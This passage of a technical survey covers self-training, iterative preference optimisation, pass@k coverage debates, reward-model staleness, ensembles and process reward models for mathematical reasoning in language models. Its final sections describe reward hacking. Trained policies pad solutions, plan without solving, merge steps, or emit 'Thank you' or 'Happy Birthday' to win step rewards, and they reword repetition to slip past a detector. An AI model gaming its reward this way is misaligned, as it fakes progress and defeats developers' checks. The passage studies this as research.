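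Accuracy on the training problems, by contrast, kept rising linearly. On the programming benchmark, whose training set is about a third the size of MATH's, the second round lowered the test score. The team suspected that the model had overfitted to the small set of problems.

The first-round improvement seems real. The trained model did well on a Hungarian school-leaving exam that the team graded by hand, and its pass@k on MATH was higher than the base model's at every k they tried.

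### Learning from wrong solutions too

STaR and ReST-EM throw wrong solutions away. Pang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), paired them with right ones instead. In each round they sampled 30 solutions to every GSM8K training problem and formed up to 10 pairs per problem. For a right solution w and a wrong solution l, the loss to minimise is

−log σ( β log [p_θ(w)/p_t(w)] − β log [p_θ(l)/p_t(l)] ) − α log p_θ(w) / |w|.

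Here p_t is the policy at the start of the round, σ is the logistic function, |w| is the length of the right solution, and α and β are constants. The first term is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which widens the gap in probability between right and wrong solutions. The second term makes the right solution itself more probable. With both terms, one round raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 55.6% to 73.1%. With DPO alone, accuracy reached only 61.8%, perhaps because the right solutions also became less probable during training.

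Accuracy rose to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% in later rounds. The gain per round shrank from 17.5 points to 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5, which Pang and colleagues took as a sign that accuracy has an upper limit when the set of problems stays fixed.

### Higher accuracy, less variety

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) examined what else changes as accuracy rises. They first fine-tuned each model on human-written solutions, then trained it in rounds with 50 sampled solutions per problem. They compared fine-tuning on correct solutions, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect ones, and alternating between the two. Accuracy generally levelled off or declined after four or five rounds.

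For the closer analysis, they trained Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K and tested its transfer to the algebra problems in MATH, which have five levels of difficulty. The GSM8K accuracies below are for each method's best round, and accuracy started at 61.8%.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Variety of solutions | Accuracy on MATH algebra | Relative gap between easiest and hardest level |
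|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 68.9% | Fell | Fell | Widened |
| DPO | 71.0% | Fell | Rose | Widened |
| Alternating | 72.8% | Fell | Fell | Widened |

Variety fell on all three of their measures: wording, meaning and the equations used. DPO kept slightly more variety of meaning than fine-tuning did.

DPO was also the only method that transferred well overall, but Wu, Li and Liu argue that it did so by fitting easier problems at the expense of harder ones. They measure the gap as the difference in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels, divided by accuracy on the easiest. A wider gap can mean that easy problems improved proportionally more, so it doesn't show that performance on hard ones suffered. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 50% on the easiest problems and from 5% to 6% on the hardest, the gap grows from 0.875 to 0.88.

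A model solved some problems only after the extra rounds of training. Given up to 64 attempts at each of these problems, the version from before those rounds solved nearly all of them. Most of the gain therefore came from making the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

The loss of transfer may not occur in larger models. Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with the alternating method again reduced variety, but accuracy on MATH rose. Size may be the reason, but this model was also trained by adjusting a small set of added weights, which may have protected its other abilities.

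### Tracking each round

In *B-STAR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of these plateaus by tracking exploration and exploitation through nine rounds of training on MATH. Exploration is the model's ability to produce several different correct solutions, which they measured as the share of problems with at least S distinct correct solutions among K samples. Exploitation is the reward's ability to pick out good solutions, measured as the share of problems where the S highest-scoring samples were all correct.

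Exploration rose at first and then declined. When the answer key was the only filter, the variety of equations dropped sharply. Adding a process reward model to the filter largely prevented the drop, possibly because filtering by the key alone favours solutions that follow the same path.

The evidence on exploitation is less clear. Zeng and colleagues describe it as diminishing in their summary, but they found that it kept improving on MATH. The measure also depends on the policy. When a larger share of the samples is correct, the top-scoring ones are more likely to be correct under any reward, so a rising figure does not mean that the reward has become better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

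Their remedy, B-STaR, adjusts the sampling temperature (how varied the samples are) and the reward threshold in every round. It chooses the settings that maximise a balance score, averaged over 600 training problems. If the filter selects n solutions to a problem, and n′ of them are distinct and correct, the score is

min(n′/n*, 1) × n′/n,

where n* is the number of correct solutions wanted per problem, 6 in their mathematics experiments. Selecting just two solutions, both correct, scores 0.33. Selecting 64 solutions of which 16 are correct scores 0.25. The best settings changed during training, with the temperature rising from 0.5 to about 1.1.

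On MATH-500, fine-tuning on human solutions gave Mistral-7B a pass@1 of 17.0% and a pass@32 of 60.8%. Continuous self-training with the answer key raised pass@1 to 23.0% but lowered pass@32 to 57.2%. B-STaR, which also used the process reward model, reached 27.8% and 67.2%. Using B-STaR's final settings from the start gave a pass@1 of only 18.2%, so changing them gradually mattered. B-STaR's advantage was smaller with the stronger Llama-3.1-8B, where it scored 29.2% and the best alternative scored 28.2%.

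### The dispute over pass@k

By 2025, reinforcement learning with an answer key had largely replaced rounds of filtering, and Yue and colleagues found the same gain in accuracy and loss of coverage on a larger scale. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
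|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps raised pass@1 on the test problems by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Over those 300 steps, pass@1 on the training problems rose by 16 points, so the model was mostly getting better at problems it had already trained on. This fits the argument in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) that overtraining lowers pass@256.

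On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. The gap in pass@k remained when they raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's.

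They concluded that this training adds no new reasoning, but they did not conclude the same about fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, which raised pass@k at every k.

### When guesses count as solutions

At large k, pass@k can count lucky guesses as successes. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that when there are few possible answers, a model sampled many times will eventually produce a correct one by accident. An AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so the chance of hitting the right one by random guessing is 64% within 1,024 tries and over 99.9% within 8,192. Language models don't guess this evenly, but a model that has learned to settle on one answer will make fewer lucky guesses, so its pass@k can fall even if it loses no sound solutions.

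Yue and colleagues checked for this problem in three ways. They removed AIME problems that the base model sometimes got right without any reasoning, and the curves still crossed on the remaining 18. They read the solutions to the hardest of these problems and found that the base model had solved 5 of 6 soundly at least once (leaving out an ambiguous case), and the trained model 4 of 6. They also tested programming, where a wrong program is unlikely to pass all the tests by luck, and the curves crossed there too.

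The programming result is the strongest of the three. The reading of solutions by eye covered very few problems, and such judgements are difficult. Yue and colleagues print two base-model solutions as correct, one of which is about the belongings of 900 residents of "Aimeville". It adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is correct.

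Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed counting a problem as solved only if both the final answer and the reasoning are correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024. Wrongly accepting some flawed solutions would probably help the base model, so that kind of error is unlikely to explain the result. However, a tendency to reject sound but untidy solutions could explain it, because base models write less tidily.

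They also offer a proof that rewarding answers alone should improve reasoning. Let a share p of solutions have sound reasoning. Sound solutions reach the right answer with probability α and unsound ones with a lower probability β. For a large group of samples whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average GRPO advantages are

- sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- unsound reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ.

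The first is always positive and the second always negative. With p = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, they are about +1.42 and −0.16.

This result is an average over all unsound solutions, but training can still favour some kinds. In this example, 27% of all solutions reach the right answer. A faulty shortcut that works half the time has a higher success rate than that, so it gets an advantage of about +0.52 and training makes it more common. The proof also assumes that α exceeds β, which is least certain when answers are easy to guess.

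### Longer training

Another objection is that most experiments stopped too early. ProRL, a project at Nvidia, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and other tasks. It used a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference policy that the penalty is measured against. ProRL reported new reasoning patterns and argued that base models perform as well only in fields where they have already had a lot of training.

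Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared the ProRL models with their base model problem by problem, using thousands of attempts at each. Some gains were real by this test, such as on one set of graph-colouring puzzles, where the trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts. On another set, the trained model solved 96% on the first attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

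In mathematics, the second ProRL model solved 9 problems that the base model never solved, and failed on 62 that the base model had solved. Outside mathematics, it gained 39 and lost 113. Losses also outnumbered gains for the other models in the study, though only slightly for some of the larger models.

The raw counts make the mathematics result look more one-sided than it is. The base model had solved 1,411 of the 1,547 problems, so the trained model could gain only the other 136, which are likely to be the hardest because they remained unsolved after thousands of attempts. It gained 6.6% of those and lost 4.4% of the 1,411. On the 2024 AIME, Wu, Xuan and colleagues report a pass@8192 of 93.3% for the base model and 83.3% for the first ProRL model. The difference is three problems, and random guessing would solve nearly every problem in that many attempts.

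*MATH-Beyond* (2025) avoids the shortage of unsolved problems by collecting ones that base models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved a modest share of them. Models trained on a stronger model's solutions did better, which suggests that the base models could learn the necessary reasoning but rarely found it on their own.

### Results from 2026

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution shrinks exponentially with its length. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a 40-step solution about once in 7,500 attempts, and its pass@256 is 3%. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, it succeeds 13% of the time and its pass@256 is practically 100%. The model can then solve a problem it almost never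 solved before, although it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's starting point. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying it directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more likely.

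A base model may also fail because it reaches the token limit, and training can fix this without improving its reasoning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) therefore counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finishes all eight of its attempts and gets every one wrong. Such gains were rare. The test is lenient, because a model that solves a problem 10% of the time would still fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. Truly new knowledge was therefore probably even rarer.

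*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the losses fall mainly on problems the base model rarely solves, because training can commit the model to a wrong approach before any correct solution turns up. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight samples contains a correct solution only 8% of the time.

The losses may be avoidable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested two base models and their trained versions on 120 AIME problems. For the first pair, training raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8% but barely changed pass@256, which went from 61.6% to 61.4%. The experimenters then let the base model write the solutions, but replaced a small number of its tokens with the trained model's choices. This hybrid kept nearly all of the pass@1 gain, at 19.0%, and raised pass@256 to 67.5%. For the second pair, the hybrid's pass@256 was 72.5%, against 68.3% for the base model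 and 66.8% for the trained one. Lucky guesses may inflate all the pass@256 figures. Still, the hybrid's results suggest that a few of the trained model's decisions account for most of its gain in accuracy, and that the rest of what it learned narrows the range of problems it can solve.

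## Retraining the reward model between rounds (2022–2025)

Unlike an answer key, a learned reward model can become less reliable as the policy changes, because it was trained on an earlier policy's solutions. The usual remedy is to label some of the new policy's solutions in each round and retrain the reward model.

### How a reward model goes stale

A reward model learns which features of a solution go with a correct answer, and some of those features are specific to the policy that generated its training data. If an early policy makes mostly arithmetic mistakes, a reward model can do well by detecting them. As training removes these mistakes, the remaining wrong solutions contain other errors, such as a misread question, and the reward model has few labelled examples of them. Training also makes wrong solutions more common when the reward model scores them highly.

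In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve mathematics problems and judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers likewise missed more of the stronger models' errors. The weaker models' wrong solutions often contained visible faults, such as contradictions, whereas the stronger models tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

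For example, suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions from either model. If the weaker model solves 40% of the problems, filtering cuts the share of wrong solutions from 60% to 34%. If the stronger model solves 80%, filtering cuts that share only from 20% to 18%.

Verifiers also rejected more correct solutions as problems got harder. They often solved the problem themselves to compare answers, and on hard problems 39% of the wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the verifier's own solution. A policy that becomes better at maths than its verifier may therefore get no reward for some of its best solutions.

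These figures compare different models rather than one model at different stages of training. The verifier and the stronger solver also come from the same family, so they may fail to recognise the same errors. Because the verifiers were general-purpose models, the drop from 68% to 17% shows that the errors became harder to spot, not that they were unfamiliar. Retraining can supply examples of unfamiliar errors, but it may not help a reward model that is too weak to recognise them. Gupta and Joshi found that nearly all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of solutions, so direct evidence from training is scarce.

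### The predicted gain from k rounds

Gao and colleagues used their single-round law for reinforcement learning to predict what retraining would achieve. In that law, the gold reward at distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) is d(α − β ln d). Now suppose training covers the same distance in k rounds of length d/k, each with a new reward model. Adding up the rounds gives

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

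This assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. The gain over a single round is βd ln k. Retraining does not change the α term, so it does not reduce the ordinary random error in the scores.

The best attainable reward is where the slope, α − β ln d + β ln k − β, equals zero. That happens at

d = k × exp(α/β − 1),

where the gold reward is β times d. The peak is therefore k times as far out as with one round, and k times as high. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula gives:

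| d | KL divergence | Gold reward, k = 1 | Gold reward, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) | 3.24 |
| 7.39 | 55 | 0 | 5.12 |
| 10.87 | 118 | −2.10 | 5.44 (peak) |

The proportional growth comes from assuming that α and β stay constant, because each round then starts a new curve and can add as much as the last. The assumption about distances only determines how far out the peak lies.

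Such growth cannot continue for ever, because accuracy in mathematics cannot exceed 100%. At any fixed d, however, the formula predicts unlimited reward given enough rounds. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula can hold only up to some value of k, because they expect the single-round law to fail over very short distances. They did not test the prediction.

### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of retraining on a general instruction-following task, not mathematics. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion was used in place of human judges. In each round, the researchers used the gold model to compare pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model on the comparisons, and then trained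 the policy against the new reward model for 6,000 steps.

They compared several options for each of three design choices:

| Design choice | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the reward model | Newest comparisons only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all comparisons pooled | Pooling did best |
| Reward for the policy | Newest reward model; the average or minimum of all rounds' scores; one model with averaged weights | With small reward models, averaging did no better than the newest model |
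| Where the policy starts | Base policy; last round's policy; a blend of earlier policies' weights | The base policy was the most reliable |

In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. When the policy restarted from the base in each round, all three ways of choosing the data prevented this collapse by the fourth round. Pooling had its clearest advantage at divergences between 50 and 200.

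Pooling also gives the reward model more data, which by itself reduces overoptimisation. The reward model trained only on the newest comparisons is better evidence that fresh data helps, because it avoided the collapse with no more data than the first-round model had.

The benefit may be smaller for a developer who starts with plenty of data, because the first round here had only about 1,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed roughly 2,000 to do clearly better than chance.

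When each round started from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A policy that restarted from the base each time, with the same data-sampling method, improved every round, so the reward data did not cause the failure. Wolf and colleagues attribute it to a loss of variety in the policy's responses after prolonged training. Blending the weights of earlier policies gave steady average improvement, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

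The results do not support growth in proportion to k, but they are not a clean test of the formula. The formula assumes that each round continues from the last and stops early enough to keep its gain. The runs that continued from round to round failed, but they went well past that stopping point. If each round instead restarts from the base, constant α and β would produce the same curve every time. The curve improved from round to round, so the coefficients must have changed. The improvements levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

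### Training the solver and the reward model together

In mathematics, Tu, Lin and colleagues retrained a process reward model alongside the policy in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (2025). They began with Qwen2.5-7B and the MATH training problems. In each of three rounds, the much larger DeepSeek-V3 marked the steps of the policy's latest solutions, and the process reward model trained further on those marks. The reward model then scored new solutions by their weakest step, and the policy trained by DPO to prefer the highest-scoring solution to the lowest.

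The policy's average accuracy on four benchmarks was 56.7% before training, 62.7% after the first round and 65.8% after the third. The best single-round method in the study reached 64.0%. The reward model also improved at finding mistaken steps, and each new version did better than the last at choosing the best of 64 solutions.

It is unclear how much of the policy's gain came from retraining the reward model, because the main comparison is with a single round of training rather than with three rounds using the original reward model. The labels also came from a stronger model, which was queried about 7,500 times a round, so the system's improvement depended partly on outside feedback.

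Tu and colleagues also tried using the reward model's mistakes as training examples, in separate single-round experiments. For each problem, they counted the solutions with the correct answer (k), took the k solutions that the reward model scored highest, and picked out any with wrong answers. They then trained the policy to prefer the highest-scoring correct solution over each of these.

The four solutions to Beth's cookie problem scored 0.80 for A, 0.85 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.30 for D. Choosing by score alone would train the policy to prefer B, which is wrong, to C. Two solutions, A and D, have the correct answer, so the new rule selects the two highest-scoring solutions, B and A, and trains the policy to prefer A to B.

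This raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 62.8% to 64.0%, but made no difference for a 3-billion-parameter model and almost none for Llama-3.1-8B. It also needs an answer key, which may make the reward model unnecessary. Qwen2.5-7B reached 63.0% when trained on random pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. For their final system, Tu and colleagues dropped the reward model and ran six rounds of DPO on pairs chosen using the answer key. This system did about as well as comparable models trained by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy had nearly levelled off after three rounds, and they then raised the sampling temperature to get more varied solutions.

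### PRIME: updating the reward model at every step

A reward model retrained once a round is still out of date part of the time. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced PRIME, which updates a process reward model at every iteration of reinforcement learning. Collecting labels for each step that often would be far too expensive, so PRIME derives its scores from final answers alone.

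The method comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The reward model is itself a language model, π_φ, and a frozen copy of the starting policy, π_ref, serves as a reference. The score of a solution y is

r(y) = c × log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)],

where c is a constant, 0.05 in PRIME. The reward model learns to make this score high for solutions with the correct answer and low for the rest, by treating σ(r), where σ is the logistic function, as the probability that the answer is correct. The two models start out identical, so every score is zero and every probability is one half.

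The logarithm of a solution's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so the total score divides into a score for each token:

r(y_t) = c × log [π_φ(y_t | earlier tokens) / π_ref(y_t | earlier tokens)].

If the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the token scores 0.05 × ln(0.6/0.3), or about +0.035. If the reward model gives it 0.1 instead, it scores about −0.055. Training on labels for whole solutions therefore produces a score for every token, but a low score may not mark a mistake. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, adding step labels from another dataset brought no further improvement.

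In each iteration of PRIME, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems. PRIME marks these against an answer key and discards problems that are too easy or too hard. The reward model then trains on the marked solutions and scores their tokens, and the policy trains on a combination of the token scores and the marks. The reward model therefore always learns from the current policy's solutions, using labels that are already needed to train the policy.

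Cui and colleagues started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven benchmarks, five of them in mathematics, compared with 36.9% for training only on whether answers matched the key. PRIME scored 78.2% on MATH-500, compared with 73.2%, and both methods scored 20.0% on the 2024 AIME. These results favour adding token scores to the reward, but do not isolate the effect of updating the reward model during training.

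Another experiment compared frozen and updated reward models. A reward model that started as a copy of the fine-tuned policy and was updated throughout gave the best results. Reward models first trained on a separate collection of solutions did worse. According to Gupta and Joshi, the frozen reward model lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. This is the most direct evidence here of staleness in mathematics, because it follows one reward model while the policy changes.

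PRIME depends on an answer key, which supplies unlimited new labels with almost no extra work. PRIME also inherits the key's errors, so a solution like D still counts as a good example. Proofs have no final answer to compare, so grading new ones requires another method.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. It needs no new labels, and its members may make different mistakes. Most of the evidence on ensembles comes from instruction-following and summarisation, not mathematics.

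Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and combined their scores in three ways:

- the mean of the five scores;
- the lowest of the five;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

Suppose all five models give a correct solution 0.5, while one gives a wrong solution 3 and the other four give it 0. The wrong solution ranks higher by mean score, 0.6 to 0.5. The correct one ranks higher if we use the lowest score, 0.5 to 0, or the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, because the wrong solution's variance of 1.44 lowers its score to −0.12.

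A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the training data, and in some experiments Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, they saw no overoptimisation when they used the lowest score or the variance penalty, but they did see it when they used the plain mean with noisy labels.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent it, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

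In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed more on responses from a policy trained against one of them.

Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In one summarisation test using best-of-n selection, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than the starting policy's summary in 90% of cases with separate pretraining, 87.3% with separate fine-tuning and 85.3% with a single reward model. But separate pretraining takes much more compute, and it did not stop the policy from exploiting errors that all the members shared. When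 Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against such an ensemble, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for general quality, and lost their numerical details when it was for factual accuracy.

A variance penalty cannot catch errors that all members of an ensemble share, because it penalises only disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles help identify borderline responses, but that far from the training data their members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports this with a proof that, as an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel and the resulting policy approaches the one that is best for the members' average reward. If that average is biased, adding members only brings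 the policy closer to the biased target.

Adding members to an ensemble can help much less when they share errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language-model judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. This corresponds to an average correlation ρ of about 0.44 between the judges' errors, using the standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds into ensembles, which worked better when the individual models were larger. By the fourth round, ensembles of 160-million-parameter models performed almost as well as pooling all the data, whether they used the average or the minimum of the models' scores.

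Fresh labels can correct an error that every reward model shares, provided the labeller does not make the same error. In mathematics, five reward models trained only on final answers would all have learned from data that marked solutions like D as correct. Another round of final-answer labels would repeat the mistake, but labels for the individual steps could correct it.

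## Rewarding each step of a solution (2023–2026)

A process reward model takes a problem and a partial solution and estimates whether the latest step is correct. It gives an eight-step solution eight scores, while an outcome reward model gives one score for the whole solution. Scoring each step can in principle catch solutions like D, which reaches the right number of cookies by adding the wrong quantities, but whether it does depends on how the developer labels the steps used to train the model.

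### Two ways to label a step

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label each step of a GPT-4-based model's solutions to MATH problems as positive, neutral or negative. The labellers mostly stopped at the first mistake. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Because labelling is expensive, the labellers mainly saw solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that had wrong final answers. The reward model had therefore misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

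*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the labellers with sampling. A second model writes several continuations from each step, and a program checks their final answers against the answer key. The step's "hard" label is 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, and its "soft" label is the fraction that do. If three of eight continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375.

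The team also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four continuations per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate, but accuracy fell with more continuations because of false positives. If a wrong step still leads to the right answer in 10% of continuations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight.

The two methods can disagree about D. A person would reject the step "4 + 2 = 6", but a continuation from that step may stop at 6, which matches the answer key. Sampled labels measure whether a step leads to the right answer, so, like the answer key, they can miss faulty reasoning that reaches it. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), neither method covers open-ended proofs.

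### Locating the mistake

Step scores are attractive mainly because they help with credit assignment, or working out which steps deserve credit or blame for the result. Solution C correctly calculates that four batches of two dozen make eight dozen, but never converts the dozens into cookies. An answer check rejects it, and GRPO lowers the probability of every token, including those in the correct first step, whereas a step score could penalise only the mistake.

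Step labels should also make the reward model easier to train. Lightman and colleagues argue that marking a whole solution wrong adds little information on a hard problem, because most solutions contain an error somewhere. Marking the first mistake shows where the error is and how many steps before it were right.

They tested this by training small reward models on the same solutions, labelled by a large process reward model. Step labels worked better than final-answer labels at every dataset size. They also worked better than whole-solution labels based on the large model's check of every step, which should exclude most correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. Showing the reward model where the mistake is therefore seems to help in itself.

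Lightman and colleagues' full-sized process reward model picked a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, choosing from 1,860 solutions to each. It did better than an outcome reward model or majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On the easiest problems, the outcome model's accuracy fell slightly as more solutions were added, while the process model's did not. But they only ranked solutions from a fixed policy and did not train a policy against the scores.

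### Why adding up scores rewards padding

Reinforcement learning usually values an action by the sum of the rewards that follow it, sometimes with later rewards discounted. Suppose a wrong solution has three steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. If the policy adds five harmless steps scored 0.9 each, such as restatements of the problem, the undiscounted total rises from 2.0 to 6.5 even though the solution is still wrong.

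| Solution | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, three steps | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Same solution with five harmless steps | 6.50 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Sound, three steps at 0.95 | 2.85 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Padding more than triples the sum, so the wrong solution now scores over twice as much as the sound one. It also raises the average, but not enough to change which solution ranks higher. The minimum stays at 0.2 because the mistake is still there. The product falls, which slightly favours short solutions.

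The choice between product and minimum mattered little when Lightman and colleagues ranked finished solutions. Ranking by the product solved 78.2% of the problems, and ranking by the minimum solved 77.6%. But they did see something like padding in an early phase of collecting labels. Labellers were extending solutions one step at a time, and many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made very little progress.

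*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports the same problem in trained policies, which raised their scores by producing nonsensical text or unnecessary steps. Its remedies limit the step rewards so that their total stays bounded. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes policies that padded their solutions with correct but unnecessary steps, and others that wrote very few steps.

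### Crediting the weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the sum for most of this trouble and propose using the minimum instead. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its credit, and the steps after it get nothing. To do this within ordinary reinforcement-learning software, they change each step score r_i to

r_i* = r_i × exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T),

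where the sum runs over all the steps and T is 0.1 in their main experiments. The lowest score gets nearly all the weight. For the wrong solution above, the new scores add up to 0.201 without padding and 0.204 with it, so the five extra steps earn almost nothing.

They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, then used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

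| Reward | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% |
| Step scores, sum | About 30% at step 80 |
| Answer check | 48.3% |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3% |
| Minimum, plus an answer check on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Training collapsed at step 25 with the sum, but with the minimum the policy reached the same MATH-500 accuracy as with the answer check, in about 30% as many training steps.

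The 53.3% average should be treated with caution because almost all of the combined reward's lead over the answer check comes from AMC23, a set of 40 contest problems. The combined reward scored 82.5% there and the answer check 60.0%, but on the other four benchmarks they averaged 46.0% and 45.3%. With the other two base models, the combined reward led by more than 3 points on those four benchmarks, so combining the rewards probably does help.

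Summing rewards does not always cause a collapse. *Math-Shepherd* rewarded each step using PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that normally adds up rewards, and raised Mistral-7B's GSM8K accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% using an outcome reward model. Its KL penalty coefficient was 40 times the one Cheng and colleagues used, which may have kept the policy from moving far enough to exploit the scores.

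### The hacking that remained

The minimum rule delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At training step 270, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the step reward kept rising. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run that used step scores alone. The table above does not show this fall because it reports the best saved version of each trained model, except the one trained with the sum rule.

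They describe three kinds of hacking:

- **Planning without solving.** The sum rule favoured steps that discussed an approach, because these scored higher than attempts to carry it out. In one example, the policy listed seven steps for simplifying a trigonometric expression but never calculated its value.
- **One enormous step.** The software treated a blank line as the end of a step. When the advantage formula penalised solutions with more steps, the policy stopped writing blank lines.
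- **No mathematical steps at all.** The policy wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. This was the commonest kind when training used only step scores.

The minimum rule cannot prevent the third kind. If a solution consists only of a polite remark scored 0.9, its minimum is 0.9, which beats a serious attempt whose weakest step scores 0.6. The reward model scores each step using only the problem and the text so far, so it cannot detect that the remark is the entire solution.

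Checking answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable in the main experiment. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a similar run, training collapsed at step 365. Long, repetitive solutions with correct final answers had begun to pass the answer check, and the collapse followed within five updates. Giving these solutions no reward did not help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

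### High rewards at near-zero accuracy

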